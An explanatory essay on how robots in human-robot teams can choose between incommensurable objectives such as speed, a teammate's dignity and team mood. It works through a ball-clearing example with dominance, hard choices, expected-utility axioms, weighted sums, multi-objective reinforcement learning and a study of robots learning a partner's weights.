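# Choosing between incommensurable objectives in human-robot teams

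## The problem: when should a robot help a slower teammate?

Human-robot teaming is the part of robotics that deals with robots that share a task with people, for instance in a warehouse, a hospital or a rescue operation. Such a robot has several objectives. It should finish the work quickly, avoid harming bystanders, and avoid humiliating its teammate or souring the mood between them. An action that serves one objective often harms another, and there is no obvious common unit for measuring speed, dignity and good humour. Objectives without a common unit are called incommensurable. Engineers face this problem because a robot needs a rule for choosing its next action. Philosophers encountered it much earlier, in choices between careers, obligations and public policies, and most of the concepts for describing it come from them.

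### Walter, Oscar and the booked field

*Relational Enhancement* (Wilson, Arnold and Scheutz, 2016) illustrates the problem with a small example. White and orange balls are scattered over a football field. Walter has to put the white balls in one bin, Oscar has to put the orange balls in another, and they must clear the field before another team arrives to use it. Their plan need not be optimal, but finishing sooner is better. Walter turns out to be faster. When he has binned his last white ball, there is an orange ball nearby, and Oscar is at the far end of the field. Should Walter pick up the orange ball?

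If Walter and Oscar are both human, most people would expect Walter to offer help, and some would find it rude of him to stand and watch. Wilson and colleagues then make Walter a robot, and the answer becomes less obvious. The robot has only ever put balls in the white bin and may not know where the orange ones go. Correct help might raise Oscar's trust in the robot, or he might trust it more if it acts only when instructed. Help might also make him feel slow and useless. Spectators might dislike seeing a robot take over a man's work, but if Oscar cannot finish alone in time, the next team loses part of its booking.

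From this the authors draw up four competing priorities:

- clear the balls as efficiently as possible;
- avoid getting in the way of the other teams and of the people who have come to watch them;
- preserve the personal dignity of one's teammates;
- keep the mood among one's teammates positive.

They do not claim that these four priorities are the only ones at stake, and they regard the four as mostly independent of one another.

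The list belongs to a wider framework called Relational Enhancement, which is intended as a guide for judging how well a human-robot team works over a long period. It has three components. Efficiency means getting the most output from the time, labour and materials available. Solidarity is the team's shared sense of what the work is, what it is for and how teammates should consider one another while doing it. Prosocial concern is attention to the wider circles of people the work affects, including respect for their norms. On the ball field, fast clearing falls under efficiency, the next team's booking under prosocial concern, and dignity and mood under solidarity.

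The components sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes conflict. An injured team member who needs attention slows production today but may come back more committed to the team. In another of the paper's cases, a robot and a human give medical help to an injured woman. She cries out when they are about to move her, and her family and neighbours insist that they stop. Speed still matters for her sake, but the team may have to work in that neighbourhood again, and the neighbours will remember how it behaved. The components therefore differ in whose interests they cover and in the time span they cover. Efficiency concerns the current task, while a loss of solidarity may damage a later task without harming the current one.

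Wilson and colleagues presented this proposal at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix in February 2016. They discussed utilities (numbers that express how good an outcome is), social norms and mental simulation as ways for Walter to decide, and favoured some combination of them. They had not implemented the norms or the simulation, and they tested nothing with a robot or human partners. Their account of how Oscar would feel is a plausible conjecture, but the scenario is a thought experiment and can only show what a decision method would have to handle.

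A year later, two of the three authors, Arnold and Scheutz, looked at everyday contact between people and robots in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*. They argued that the more realistic ethical problem there is how to prioritise multiple interests, rather than the emergencies that much public discussion of robot ethics concerned, such as whom a self-driving car should hit. One of their examples is a powered vehicle for a child in therapy, which can steer away from obstacles by itself. The therapists may want the vehicle to override what the child wants at that moment, for the sake of the child's longer-term interest in learning to steer. Somebody has to decide how much each interest counts, even though there is no emergency.

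### The example in figures

Walter's choice is easier to analyse with numbers, so the table gives some invented for illustration. The clock starts when Walter has binned its last white ball, and the next team's booking begins six minutes later.

| Walter's action | Minutes to finish | Minutes the next team waits | Oscar's dignity | Team mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help at once | 4 | 0 | low | middle |
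| Ask first | 5 | 0 | middle | high |
| Leave Oscar to it | 9 | 3 | high | low |
| Ask repeatedly until he answers | 10 | 4 | middle | low |

Under "Help at once", Walter starts on the orange balls without saying anything. "Ask first" adds a minute, and Oscar says yes. Under "Leave Oscar to it", Oscar finishes his own job and keeps his pride, but the robot sits idle while the impatient team watches. The last row uses a detail from Wilson and colleagues, whose Walter repeats its request whenever Oscar doesn't respond. Here the interruptions slow Oscar down and annoy him. The table treats the result of each action as certain, which no real robot could do.

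The columns use different kinds of scale. Minutes have a zero and a fixed size, so nine minutes is five more than four. Low, middle and high only give an order, and the step from low to middle may be much smaller than the step from middle to high. Even the two columns in minutes measure different things, the time of the people doing the work and the time of strangers with a right to the field. Adding them together requires deciding how many minutes of one are worth a minute of the other.

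### Three claims that people run together

Saying that Walter's objectives "cannot be weighed against each other" could mean that they have no common unit. It could also mean that no single set of weights suits every situation, where a weight is the number that determines how much an objective counts relative to the others in a weighted sum. Or it could mean that some choices are hard, in the sense that neither option is better and the two are not equally good either. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences for a robot's designer.

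Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" in different ways, which makes it harder to tell a hard choice from a missing common unit. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher whose work shaped much of the debate, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not of equal value, so that choosing between them is hard. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Incommensurable Values*, follows him. The philosopher Ruth Chang prefers to reserve the word for values that lack a common unit. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes six ideas that have gone under the name, including incompatibility, where one cannot fully achieve two values together. Incompatibility is a much weaker condition than lacking a common unit. Two investments can compete for the same savings even though money measures both. Walter cannot have both the fastest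 finish and the greatest respect for Oscar's dignity in one action, but this does not prove that the two lack a common unit.

### No common unit

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Aristotle applied the idea to values and suggested that some are too different to all be measured in one unit, such as money. In Chang's terms, two values are incommensurable if no cardinal scale measures both. A cardinal scale has units, like a yardstick or a thermometer, so we can state how large a difference is. Without such a scale, nobody can say that Oscar's dignity is worth twenty units more than the next team's three minutes, or three times as much.

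Chang distinguishes a weak version of the claim, that no single unit measures all values, from a strong version, that no single unit measures even two of them. Under the weak version, Walter's designer could still count a minute of a stranger's waiting as two minutes of the team's own time, combine those columns into one, and keep dignity and mood separate. The strong version rules out even that combination as an accurate measure. Aristotle hinted that a stipulated currency might work well enough for practical purposes, and much of engineering relies on the same hope.

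Two things can be ranked without a common unit to measure the difference between them, though people often assume otherwise. The Pythagoreans could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side without having a number for the difference. Chang, in *Introduction*, her opening essay to a 1997 collection on the subject, observes that one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units.

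One option can be clearly better than another even when there are several objectives. Let *a*ᵢ be how well option *a* does on objective *i*, with higher values always better, so fewer minutes means a higher value. Then *a* dominates *b* if *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every objective and *a*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ for at least one. This definition compares speed only with speed and dignity only with dignity, so it needs neither a common unit nor weights. A designer could score low, middle and high as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 2 and 50, and the same options would dominate.

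"Leave Oscar to it" dominates "Ask repeatedly until he answers". It takes nine minutes instead of ten, keeps the next team waiting three minutes instead of four, is better for Oscar's dignity, and is equal on mood. "Ask first" also dominates the repeated requests, since it is equal on dignity and better on every other measure. Walter can therefore rule out the repeated requests, however anyone weighs speed against dignity. The other three options make up the Pareto set, the options that no other option dominates, because "Help at once" is the fastest, "Leave Oscar to it" is the best for his dignity, and "Ask first" is the best for the mood.

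"Help at once" stays in the set only because "ask first" takes a minute longer. "Ask first" equals it on waiting and is better on both dignity and mood, so it would dominate if the question took no time. If the question took two seconds, neither option would dominate the other, but hardly anyone would hesitate to ask first, because the loss is trivial and in return Oscar keeps some dignity and the mood improves. Rankings of this sort don't need a common unit either. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) compares what an apple pie contributes to a person's well-being with what a lifetime achievement contributes. The achievement plainly contributes more, even though no unit measures both.

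Donald Regan uses such cases to argue that all values share a measure. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates his argument with a fine musical career and a bad legal one. The musical career is better overall, although even a bad lawyer does more than a musician to protect people's legal rights. Neither career is better in every respect, so whoever ranks them must have weighed a large gain against a small loss, which Regan takes as a sign of a common measure. The challenge is fair, because a bare order of importance among values does not explain why the size of a gain should matter. But his argument does not show that the values share a unit. A rough range of values can be enough to know that a gain is far larger than a loss, just as one can tell a hill from a mountain without surveying either. When the amounts are closer, a rough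 range may not give an answer, while a true unit always would.

### No fixed weights

If dignity and waiting time had a common unit, a given amount of one would make up for a fixed amount of the other in every situation. Chang notes that without a common unit, there is no rate of substitution between them. Anyone who denies that there is such a unit will therefore doubt that a fixed set of weights could be accurate. One can also doubt the weights without denying a common unit, and this doubt is Wilson and colleagues' most direct claim. They think it unlikely that any utilities for the four priorities would be right in all scenarios, because speed matters most in some, Oscar's dignity in others, and the people waiting at the gate in others.

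David Wiggins, an English philosopher, proposed that two values are incommensurable when there is no general way in which they trade off across all the situations where they figure. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that this leaves open whether each situation has a right answer. Henry Richardson distinguished strong commensurability, where one common value ranks the options in every conflict, from weak commensurability, where some value ranks the options in each conflict but it may be a different value each time. A designer who accepts only weak commensurability could hold that promptness decides when a team is waiting and that Oscar's dignity decides on an empty field. Walter would then have no fixed weights and would never face a hard choice.

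The right action can change even when the weights do not. Suppose nobody has booked the field. The waiting column is then zero in every row, and "Leave Oscar to it" may well come out on top with the same weights. To argue against fixed weights, one has to hold the amounts steady and show, for example, that the same injury to Oscar's pride outweighs ten minutes of waiting in one setting and only two in another. Even then, a defender of fixed weights can reply that the settings differ in some further objective missing from the list. That reply is sometimes correct, but repeating it for every awkward case makes the list so long that "one set of weights for all situations" no longer gives a designer much guidance.

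### Hard choices and the small-improvement test

In a typical hard choice, according to Chang's *Hard Choices*, one option is better in some of the respects that matter, the other is better in different respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. "Overall" always refers to some consideration that governs the comparison. With respect to speed alone, "Help at once" beats "Leave Oscar to it", so the choice is easy. It can become hard only when the question is what Walter ought to do given all four objectives.

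A person who finds neither option better may simply have found a tie. Philosophers tell the two situations apart with the small-improvement test: if slightly improving one of two options still does not make it the better one, the two were not equal. Chang's illustration is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You try both, and neither does. Someone adds a dollop of whipped cream to the pie. The pie with cream is tastier than the pie without it, but you may still find it no tastier than the sorbet. Had the plain pie and the sorbet been equally tasty, the cream would have tipped the balance. In general form, with A+ as an improved version of A:

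1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, since whatever is better than one of two equals is also better than the other.

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces the idea to a hint in Leonard Savage's 1954 work on decision theory and a full version for preferences in R. Duncan Luce's 1958 work. Luce credited it to Howard Raiffa. Raz later applied it to a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, in which a slightly better legal career is still not better than the musical one.

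On the ball field, let A be "Leave Oscar to it" and B be "Help at once". Suppose that Walter's designer, after careful thought, judges neither to be better. Now let Oscar work slightly faster, so that he finishes in eight and a half minutes and the next team waits two and a half, with dignity and mood unchanged. The new version dominates the old one, so the second premise clearly holds. If the designer still does not consider the new version better than "Help at once", the original options were not equal, and he faces a hard choice. If he now considers it better because of the half-minute saved, the original options may well have been equal, or close to it.

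The conclusion depends on the judgements in the first and third premises, and critics dispute both. Some say that one option is in fact better, or that the two are equal, and that the person judging does not know which. Chang replies that the eater is the authority on what tastes better to her at that moment, so there is no hidden fact for her to discover. This reply applies only partly to Walter. Oscar may have that kind of authority over whether an offer of help humiliates him, but Walter and its designer do not. They could hesitate just as they would in a hard choice, simply because they do not know how Oscar feels. More information about Oscar would end that hesitation, but it would not resolve a hard choice. Other critics hold that "better", like "bald", has borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Chang thinks that the options in a hard choice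 are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

A hard choice is a counterexample to completeness, the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Much of decision theory makes this assumption. It is also built into any robot that gives each option a number and picks the highest, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Such a robot has to treat a hard choice as a win for one option or as a tie. If it treats "Help at once" and "Leave Oscar to it" as tied, Oscar's extra half-minute is enough to make it let him work, although the designer in the example found that the half-minute did not settle the choice.

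Three options remain in Walter's Pareto set because dominance uses too little information to rank them. A designer with firm views about the next team's rights may still rank all three with confidence, so the set does not show that completeness fails. Where completeness does fail, what Walter may do depends on the standard for a justified choice. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts two standards that the economist Amartya Sen distinguished. Optimisation requires an option that is at least as good as every other. If the choice between "Help at once" and "Leave Oscar to it" is hard, neither option meets that requirement. Maximisation requires only an option that is not worse than any other, so if those were Walter's only two options, it could take either.

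## Put every objective on one scale

A robot that may take either of two options still has to choose one, and in doing so it gives up some of one objective for some of another. When Walter asks first, for instance, the team gives up a minute for the sake of Oscar's dignity and the mood. Defenders of a single scale argue that since every action implies a trade-off, the designer should state the rates of exchange openly and apply them everywhere.

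A robot that always trades minutes for dignity at the same rate also avoids one kind of waste. Suppose Walter's rate varies. On Monday it lets the team lose three minutes to save Oscar one step of dignity, and on Tuesday it refuses to lose one minute to save him the same amount. Over the two days, the team has lost three minutes and Oscar has kept one step. If Walter had made the opposite choice each day, Oscar would still have kept one step, but the team would have lost only one minute. This argument assumes that a step of dignity is the same size on both days, which critics of fixed weights doubt.

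### From four axioms to one utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, gave the single scale its best-known foundation in the 1940s. They listed conditions on a chooser's preferences and proved that anyone who meets them acts as if maximising one number, expected utility. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate these conditions for artificial agents. Let A, B and C be gambles over outcomes, where a certain outcome counts as a gamble with only one result. Write A ≿ B for "A is at least as good as B", and *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. The axioms are:

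1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
3. Independence: for any C and any *p* between 0 and 1, A ≿ B exactly when *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≿ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C.
4. Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then there is some *p* for which B and *p*A + (1 − *p*)C are equally good.

Independence means that a possible outcome common to both options should not affect the choice between them. If Walter's designer prefers that Walter ask rather than help, she should still prefer it when there is an even chance that a storm will end the job whatever Walter does. Continuity rules out objectives of infinite importance. Someone violates it if they would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of humiliating Oscar, however much time it saved.

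According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that A ≿ B exactly when *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B), and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The preferences determine *u* except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

This result is powerful, but a designer might want more than it establishes. The chooser only acts *as if* maximising a number, so Chang could accept the theorem and still deny that any unit measures both dignity and time. The theorem also assigns utility to whole outcomes. Treating that utility as a weighted sum of speed, waiting, dignity and mood requires an assumption beyond the axioms, that the value of a gain on one objective does not depend on the levels of the others. The axioms also concern a single set of preferences,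 while the ball field involves Oscar, the next team and the designer, who may disagree.

Completeness is the most contested axiom for a robot with several objectives. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the dispute, citing Chang on virtues such as justice and mercy, and note that the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the axiom in 1962. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves questioned the axiom. A robot can pick one of two options without ranking them, so the need to act does not establish completeness.

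### What a single reward requires

Walter makes many choices in a shift, and each affects the next. Engineers often handle such sequences with reinforcement learning. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the total reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected total of a single reward can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

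The four axioms already provide a reward of sorts. At each step, the designer can pay the agent the change in utility that the step brings, *u*(history with the step) − *u*(history without it). But this reward depends on everything that has happened so far, and a robot with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Utility then has the form

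*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) · *u*(*h*),

where *t* is a step, *h* is the history that follows it, *r* is the reward for the step, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two histories can therefore shrink the difference in value between them, but it cannot reverse their order.

Good manners often make the better action depend on what came before. The designer may prefer Walter to say nothing rather than apologise out of the blue, but prefer an apology if Walter has just taken one of Oscar's balls without asking. Adding the same earlier step to both options changes which is better, so no Markov reward based only on the latest action can express the preference. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that such tasks exist, and it gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task has a suitable reward and construct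 one if it does.

Engineers can often fix the problem by having the robot track more information. If Walter's description of the situation includes "I took a ball without asking", the reward for apologising can depend on that entry. Bowling and colleagues cite later work showing that this kind of construction resolves one class of counterexample. But Walter's designer would have to foresee which past events still matter to Oscar, such as how often Walter has already interrupted him.

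Bowling and colleagues also consider the complaint that one number cannot capture several objectives. Their example is a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They report a proof that a vector of rewards, with one entry per objective, can express preferences that a single Markov reward cannot. They add that these extra preferences violate at least one axiom. The proof does not settle whether defenders of the single scale are right to call these preferences irrational or critics are right to call the axiom too strict.

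### The weighted sum on the ball field

Turning scores on several objectives into one number is called scalarisation, and the usual method is a weighted sum:

*U*(*a*) = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ.

As before, *a*ᵢ is the score of option *a* on objective *i*. The weights *w*ᵢ are positive and add up to 1. To apply this method to Walter's choice, we first drop "Ask repeatedly until he answers", since other options dominate it. We then rescale each column so that the worst remaining entry scores 0 and the best scores 1. Finishing times run from four to nine minutes, so five minutes scores (9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = 0.8. We code low, middle and high as 0, 0.5 and 1.

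| Walter's action | Time (weight 0.6) | Waiting (0.1) | Dignity (0.25) | Mood (0.05) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help at once | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.755 |
| Leave Oscar to it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 |

With these weights, Walter asks first. A designer who cares more about dignity could set the weights to 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, and "Leave Oscar to it" would then score highest, with 0.70 against 0.63 for "Ask first".

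An advantage of the method is that anyone can work out the rates of exchange and object to them. In the table, a minute of the team's time is worth 0.6/5 = 0.12 and a minute of the next team's waiting is worth 0.1/3, or about 0.033, so the designer has weighted the team's own time 3.6 times as heavily. Raising Oscar's dignity from low to high is worth about two minutes of work.

The scores for dignity are less secure because the original table only placed middle between low and high. If the designer codes middle as 0.1 instead of 0.5, "Ask first" drops to 0.655 and "Help at once" wins with 0.725, even though the situation on the field and the order of the three levels are the same. Walter helps at once whenever the code for middle is below 0.38.

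Rescaling can also let an option that nobody would choose change the choice between the other two. If middle dignity is coded as 0.35, "Help at once" beats "Ask first" by 0.725 to 0.7175. Putting the repeated requests back in the table makes the slowest time ten minutes. That raises the time score of "Ask first" from 0.8 to 0.833 and its total to 0.7375, so "Ask first" wins. A designer can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance and adjusting the weights to match them.

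Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory offers a reply to the recoding example. The designer compares two prospects that differ only in Oscar's dignity. One gives a middle level for certain, and the other gives a high level with probability *p* and a low level otherwise. By continuity, she finds the two equally good at some *p*, and that *p* is the correct code for middle. Walter should ask if it is 0.5 and help if it is 0.1. The code is then a judgement about how bad a partial loss of dignity is, so the designer can no longer choose it for convenience. But the method needs someone who can answer such questions consistently, and Oscar is probably better placed to do so than the designer.

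### A compromise that no weights select

Weighted sums have another limitation, which better coding cannot remove. Three options might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on speed and dignity. The first is fast but humiliating, the second is slow but respectful, and the third is a compromise. No option dominates another. If speed has weight *w* and dignity has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sums are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the compromise loses whatever the weights are. A designer therefore cannot use weights to express a preference for avoiding complete failure on either objective.

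She can express it with a nonlinear utility, in which the value of a gain depends on how much the robot already has. One such utility takes the smaller of the two scores, which gives 0, 0 and 0.4, so the compromise wins. Multiplying the scores gives 0, 0 and 0.16, which also selects the compromise. Both rules still rank every option by one number, so the example counts against weighted sums but doesn't weaken the case for a single utility.

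Walter could also toss a coin each day to choose between the two extreme options. Averaged over many days, the scores would be (0.5, 0.5), and the smaller is 0.5, which beats the compromise. On any particular day, however, one objective fails completely and the smaller score is 0, so the average of the daily utilities is 0 and the compromise does better. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give the standard names for the two criteria. Scalarised expected return applies the utility function to the average scores, and suits a policy that will run many times if only the overall balance matters. Expected scalarised return applies it to each run and then takes the average, and suits cases where every run should be balanced. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes expected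 scalarised return as particularly important when a policy can run only once.

The choice between them is partly moral. Oscar might accept a bad Monday if Tuesday makes up for it, but a visiting team that loses its booking may never come back for a better day. The axioms support averaging the utilities of the individual runs. If Walter judges the average scores instead, he rates (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equally good but a coin toss between them as better than either, which violates independence.

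### Keeping the rewards separate

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the most refined form of the single-scale view. The environment gives the agent a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and a separate utility function describes what the user wants. The 2014 survey includes the function that combines the rewards in the problem statement, so a designer has to ask what the user values before deciding which policies to look for. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to tasks with a single reward and suggest that it could help an agent learn policies for objectives that are still uncertain.

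If the weights are unknown during training, the robot can learn policies for many different weights, and the user can choose among them afterwards. The designer then doesn't have to guess what a minute of waiting is worth. The user can see how the robot behaves under each set of weights and change them without retraining it. Each choice still relies on one utility function, but the user, who is closer to the situation, chooses it after training.

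*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for an adult-sized humanoid robot. The robot has to walk at the speed its operator commands, but it should also yield when a person gently pushes or pulls it. These aims conflict if someone pulls the robot backwards while the operator tells it to walk forwards. The researchers trained one policy that takes the weights as an input. For each training episode, they drew the weight on obeying the command at random between 0 and 2, and set the weight on yielding so that the two added up to 2. A third weight covered stability, energy use and similar requirements.

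In simulation, the researchers ordered the robot to walk forwards at one metre per second while forces of 10, 20 or 30 newtons pulled it backwards. As they raised the weight from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, the robot fairly smoothly shifted towards following the command more closely and yielding less. At the top of the range, it followed commands about as accurately as a conventional policy. When the force came from the side, intermediate weights made the robot walk diagonally, which served both aims. The researchers could also switch the weights while the robot was walking, and they tested the policy on a physical robot.

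Leng and colleagues first had to put a force and a speed on a common scale. They multiplied the force by a constant to get the speed at which the robot should give way, and chose the constant so that these speeds fell within the usual range of commands. The conversion has some basis in physics, since resistance often grows in proportion to speed, and the robot's behaviour stayed much the same across a moderate range of constants. No similar law converts a loss of dignity into seconds. A user can adjust the weight on dignity at any time, but only after someone has decided how to score it.

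### Rewards after deployment

With a weighted sum, Walter does not need to keep a running total for each objective. Past gains and losses add the same amount to the value of every remaining option, so the best next action depends only on the present situation. This no longer holds with a nonlinear utility. If the utility is the smaller of two totals, for example, Walter should favour whichever objective is behind, so it has to know which one that is.

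Vamplew and Foale found that the field had overlooked a practical consequence of nonlinear utility. A conventional agent no longer needs rewards once it has finished learning, because its policy depends only on the state of the environment. An agent with a nonlinear utility generally needs its accumulated rewards as part of its input, so it must keep observing them, or an estimate of them, after deployment. Exceptions include environments with no randomness and tasks that give a reward only at the end.

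In their example, an agent's first action earns either (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability. It can then add (4, 0) or (0, 4), and its utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that sees the first reward adds the missing half and always ends with (4, 4), a utility of 4. An agent that cannot see it guesses wrong half the time and averages a utility of 2.

For physical robots this may be expensive. Vamplew and Foale describe robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle liquids while thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers measured their rewards. With a single reward, the designer can remove this equipment after training. With several rewards and a nonlinear utility, the robot may still need it, and it will choose its actions badly if a reward sensor fails, even if its other sensors work.

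Walter can still use a clock to calculate the reward for speed, but he has no comparable way to measure the rewards for dignity and mood. During training, the designer could ask Oscar after every ball how he felt. On a working day, the questions would take time and might annoy him, which would change the mood they are supposed to measure. The robot could instead estimate his feelings from his face, voice or pace of work. Vamplew and Foale recommend a learned model of the rewards in such cases, but they warn against just attaching one to a finished policy. In their example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), which never occurs. Similarly, if unrequested help humiliates Oscar on half of days and pleases him on the other half, a model that predicts his average reaction will be wrong every day.

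The paper extends the example with a safe route that always yields (3, 3). An agent that can see its rewards should ignore this route because it can reach 4, but an agent that cannot see them should take the safe route because 3 is better than an average of 2. The designer should therefore train the robot with the same information it will have at work. If Walter cannot tell how Oscar feels, the best policy may be a cautious habit, such as always asking first, even though a more perceptive robot could sometimes skip the question.

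### Learning the weights from people

A robot can also try to infer the weights. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. Another method is to show people pairs of outcomes and ask which they prefer. The usual statistical model of their answers, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that someone prefers A to B as 1/(1 + e^−(*U*(A) − *U*(B))). The probability is one half when the utilities are equal and approaches 1 as *U*(A) − *U*(B) grows. The robot then looks for the utilities that best fit the answers.

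These methods usually assume a single scale from the start. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025), a theoretical paper, takes as its first assumption that some set of weights governs a person's preferences. An algorithm with this assumption will return the best-fitting weights even for someone who has no stable ones. Drago and colleagues note that researchers commonly discard cases where a person declines to choose between two outcomes, and they propose a model that accepts "incomparable" as an answer.

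Different people may also need different weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, sort people into groups and learn a set of weights and a policy for each. They allow the groups to disagree about how much a value matters, but assume near-consensus about what counts as serving it. That assumption may not hold for dignity. One teammate may regard unrequested help as an insult and another as a courtesy, and different weights would not capture that disagreement. So far the researchers have tested the method only on two simulated problems.

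### An experiment with a robot that learns its partner's weights

The most direct test of learned weights in a human-robot team is *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat et al., 2023), a University of Michigan study of whether a robot gains from adopting its partner's priorities. Participants played a computer simulation in which a soldier searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a robotic adviser recommended either sending in an armoured robot first or going straight in. The armoured robot took about 15 seconds to deploy, but without it, a soldier who met a gunman lost 5 points of health. Participants made the final decision, then rated their trust in the adviser on a slider.

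The two objectives were saving health and saving time. The researchers modelled each side's reward as

*R* = −*w* · (health lost) − (1 − *w*) · (time lost),

so the adviser had to learn only one number, *w*. It started with a prior, a set of initial beliefs about *w*, and updated it whenever the participant followed or rejected a recommendation. The calculation also used an estimate of trust. The model assumed that people follow a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise tend to choose whatever their own weights favour. Its estimate of trust rose when the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative by the participant's weights, and fell when it did not.

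Every participant completed three missions, each with a different adviser, and the researchers varied the order. The non-learner assumed that the participant shared its weights. The non-adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but based its recommendations on its own weights. The adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights and adopted them.

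The participants in both experiments were students at the university. In Experiment 1, with 30 participants, the prior came from data on earlier players of the same game, who mostly cared more about health than time. In Experiment 2, with 24 participants, the adviser started with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *w* as equally likely.

| Average result | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
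|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1: informed prior* | | | |
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the adviser (7-point scale) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| *Experiment 2: uniform prior* | | | |
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
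| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the adviser (7-point scale) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the informed prior, adopting the participant's weights brought no detectable benefit. The only significant difference was that participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that people may have found an adviser with shifting priorities harder to predict. With the uniform prior, the adaptive learner did clearly better on trust, agreement and intention to rely on it. Participants also reported less frustration and thought they had performed better. Measured team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment.

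The non-adaptive learner is the most informative comparison in Experiment 2 because it also estimated the participant's weights but earned hardly more trust than the non-learner. A robot apparently gains little trust by estimating its partner's priorities unless it acts on them. The adaptive learner may have earned more trust partly because people trust an adviser who recommends what they already planned to do. The results do not show that it helped participants search the town better, though a sample of 24 people could easily miss a modest difference.

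The study also differs greatly from Walter's problem. Its two objectives were measured in seconds and points of health, and nobody's dignity was at stake. The performance measure was a weighted sum of health and time remaining, with weights that participants had set on a slider before each mission. The experiment therefore used a single scale and could not test whether one exists. The paper acknowledges that it covers only two objectives and two actions, and that a preference for health was to be expected in such a game. In related simulations, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) found that matching a partner's weights matters for trust when the overall risk of the task is high.

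A partner's weights may also be the wrong ones to adopt. If Oscar does not care about the next team and Walter learns its weights from him, Walter will let that team wait. Oscar might trust Walter more as a result. Weights that protect bystanders have to come partly from someone other than the teammate.

### Are the utilities arbitrary?

Wilson and colleagues accept that maximising utility suits efficiency, where a planner can estimate how long each teammate will take and divide the balls so that the team finishes as soon as possible. But they doubt that it extends to solidarity and prosocial concern, because they see no principled way to weigh a feeling of competence or a neighbour's goodwill against speed.

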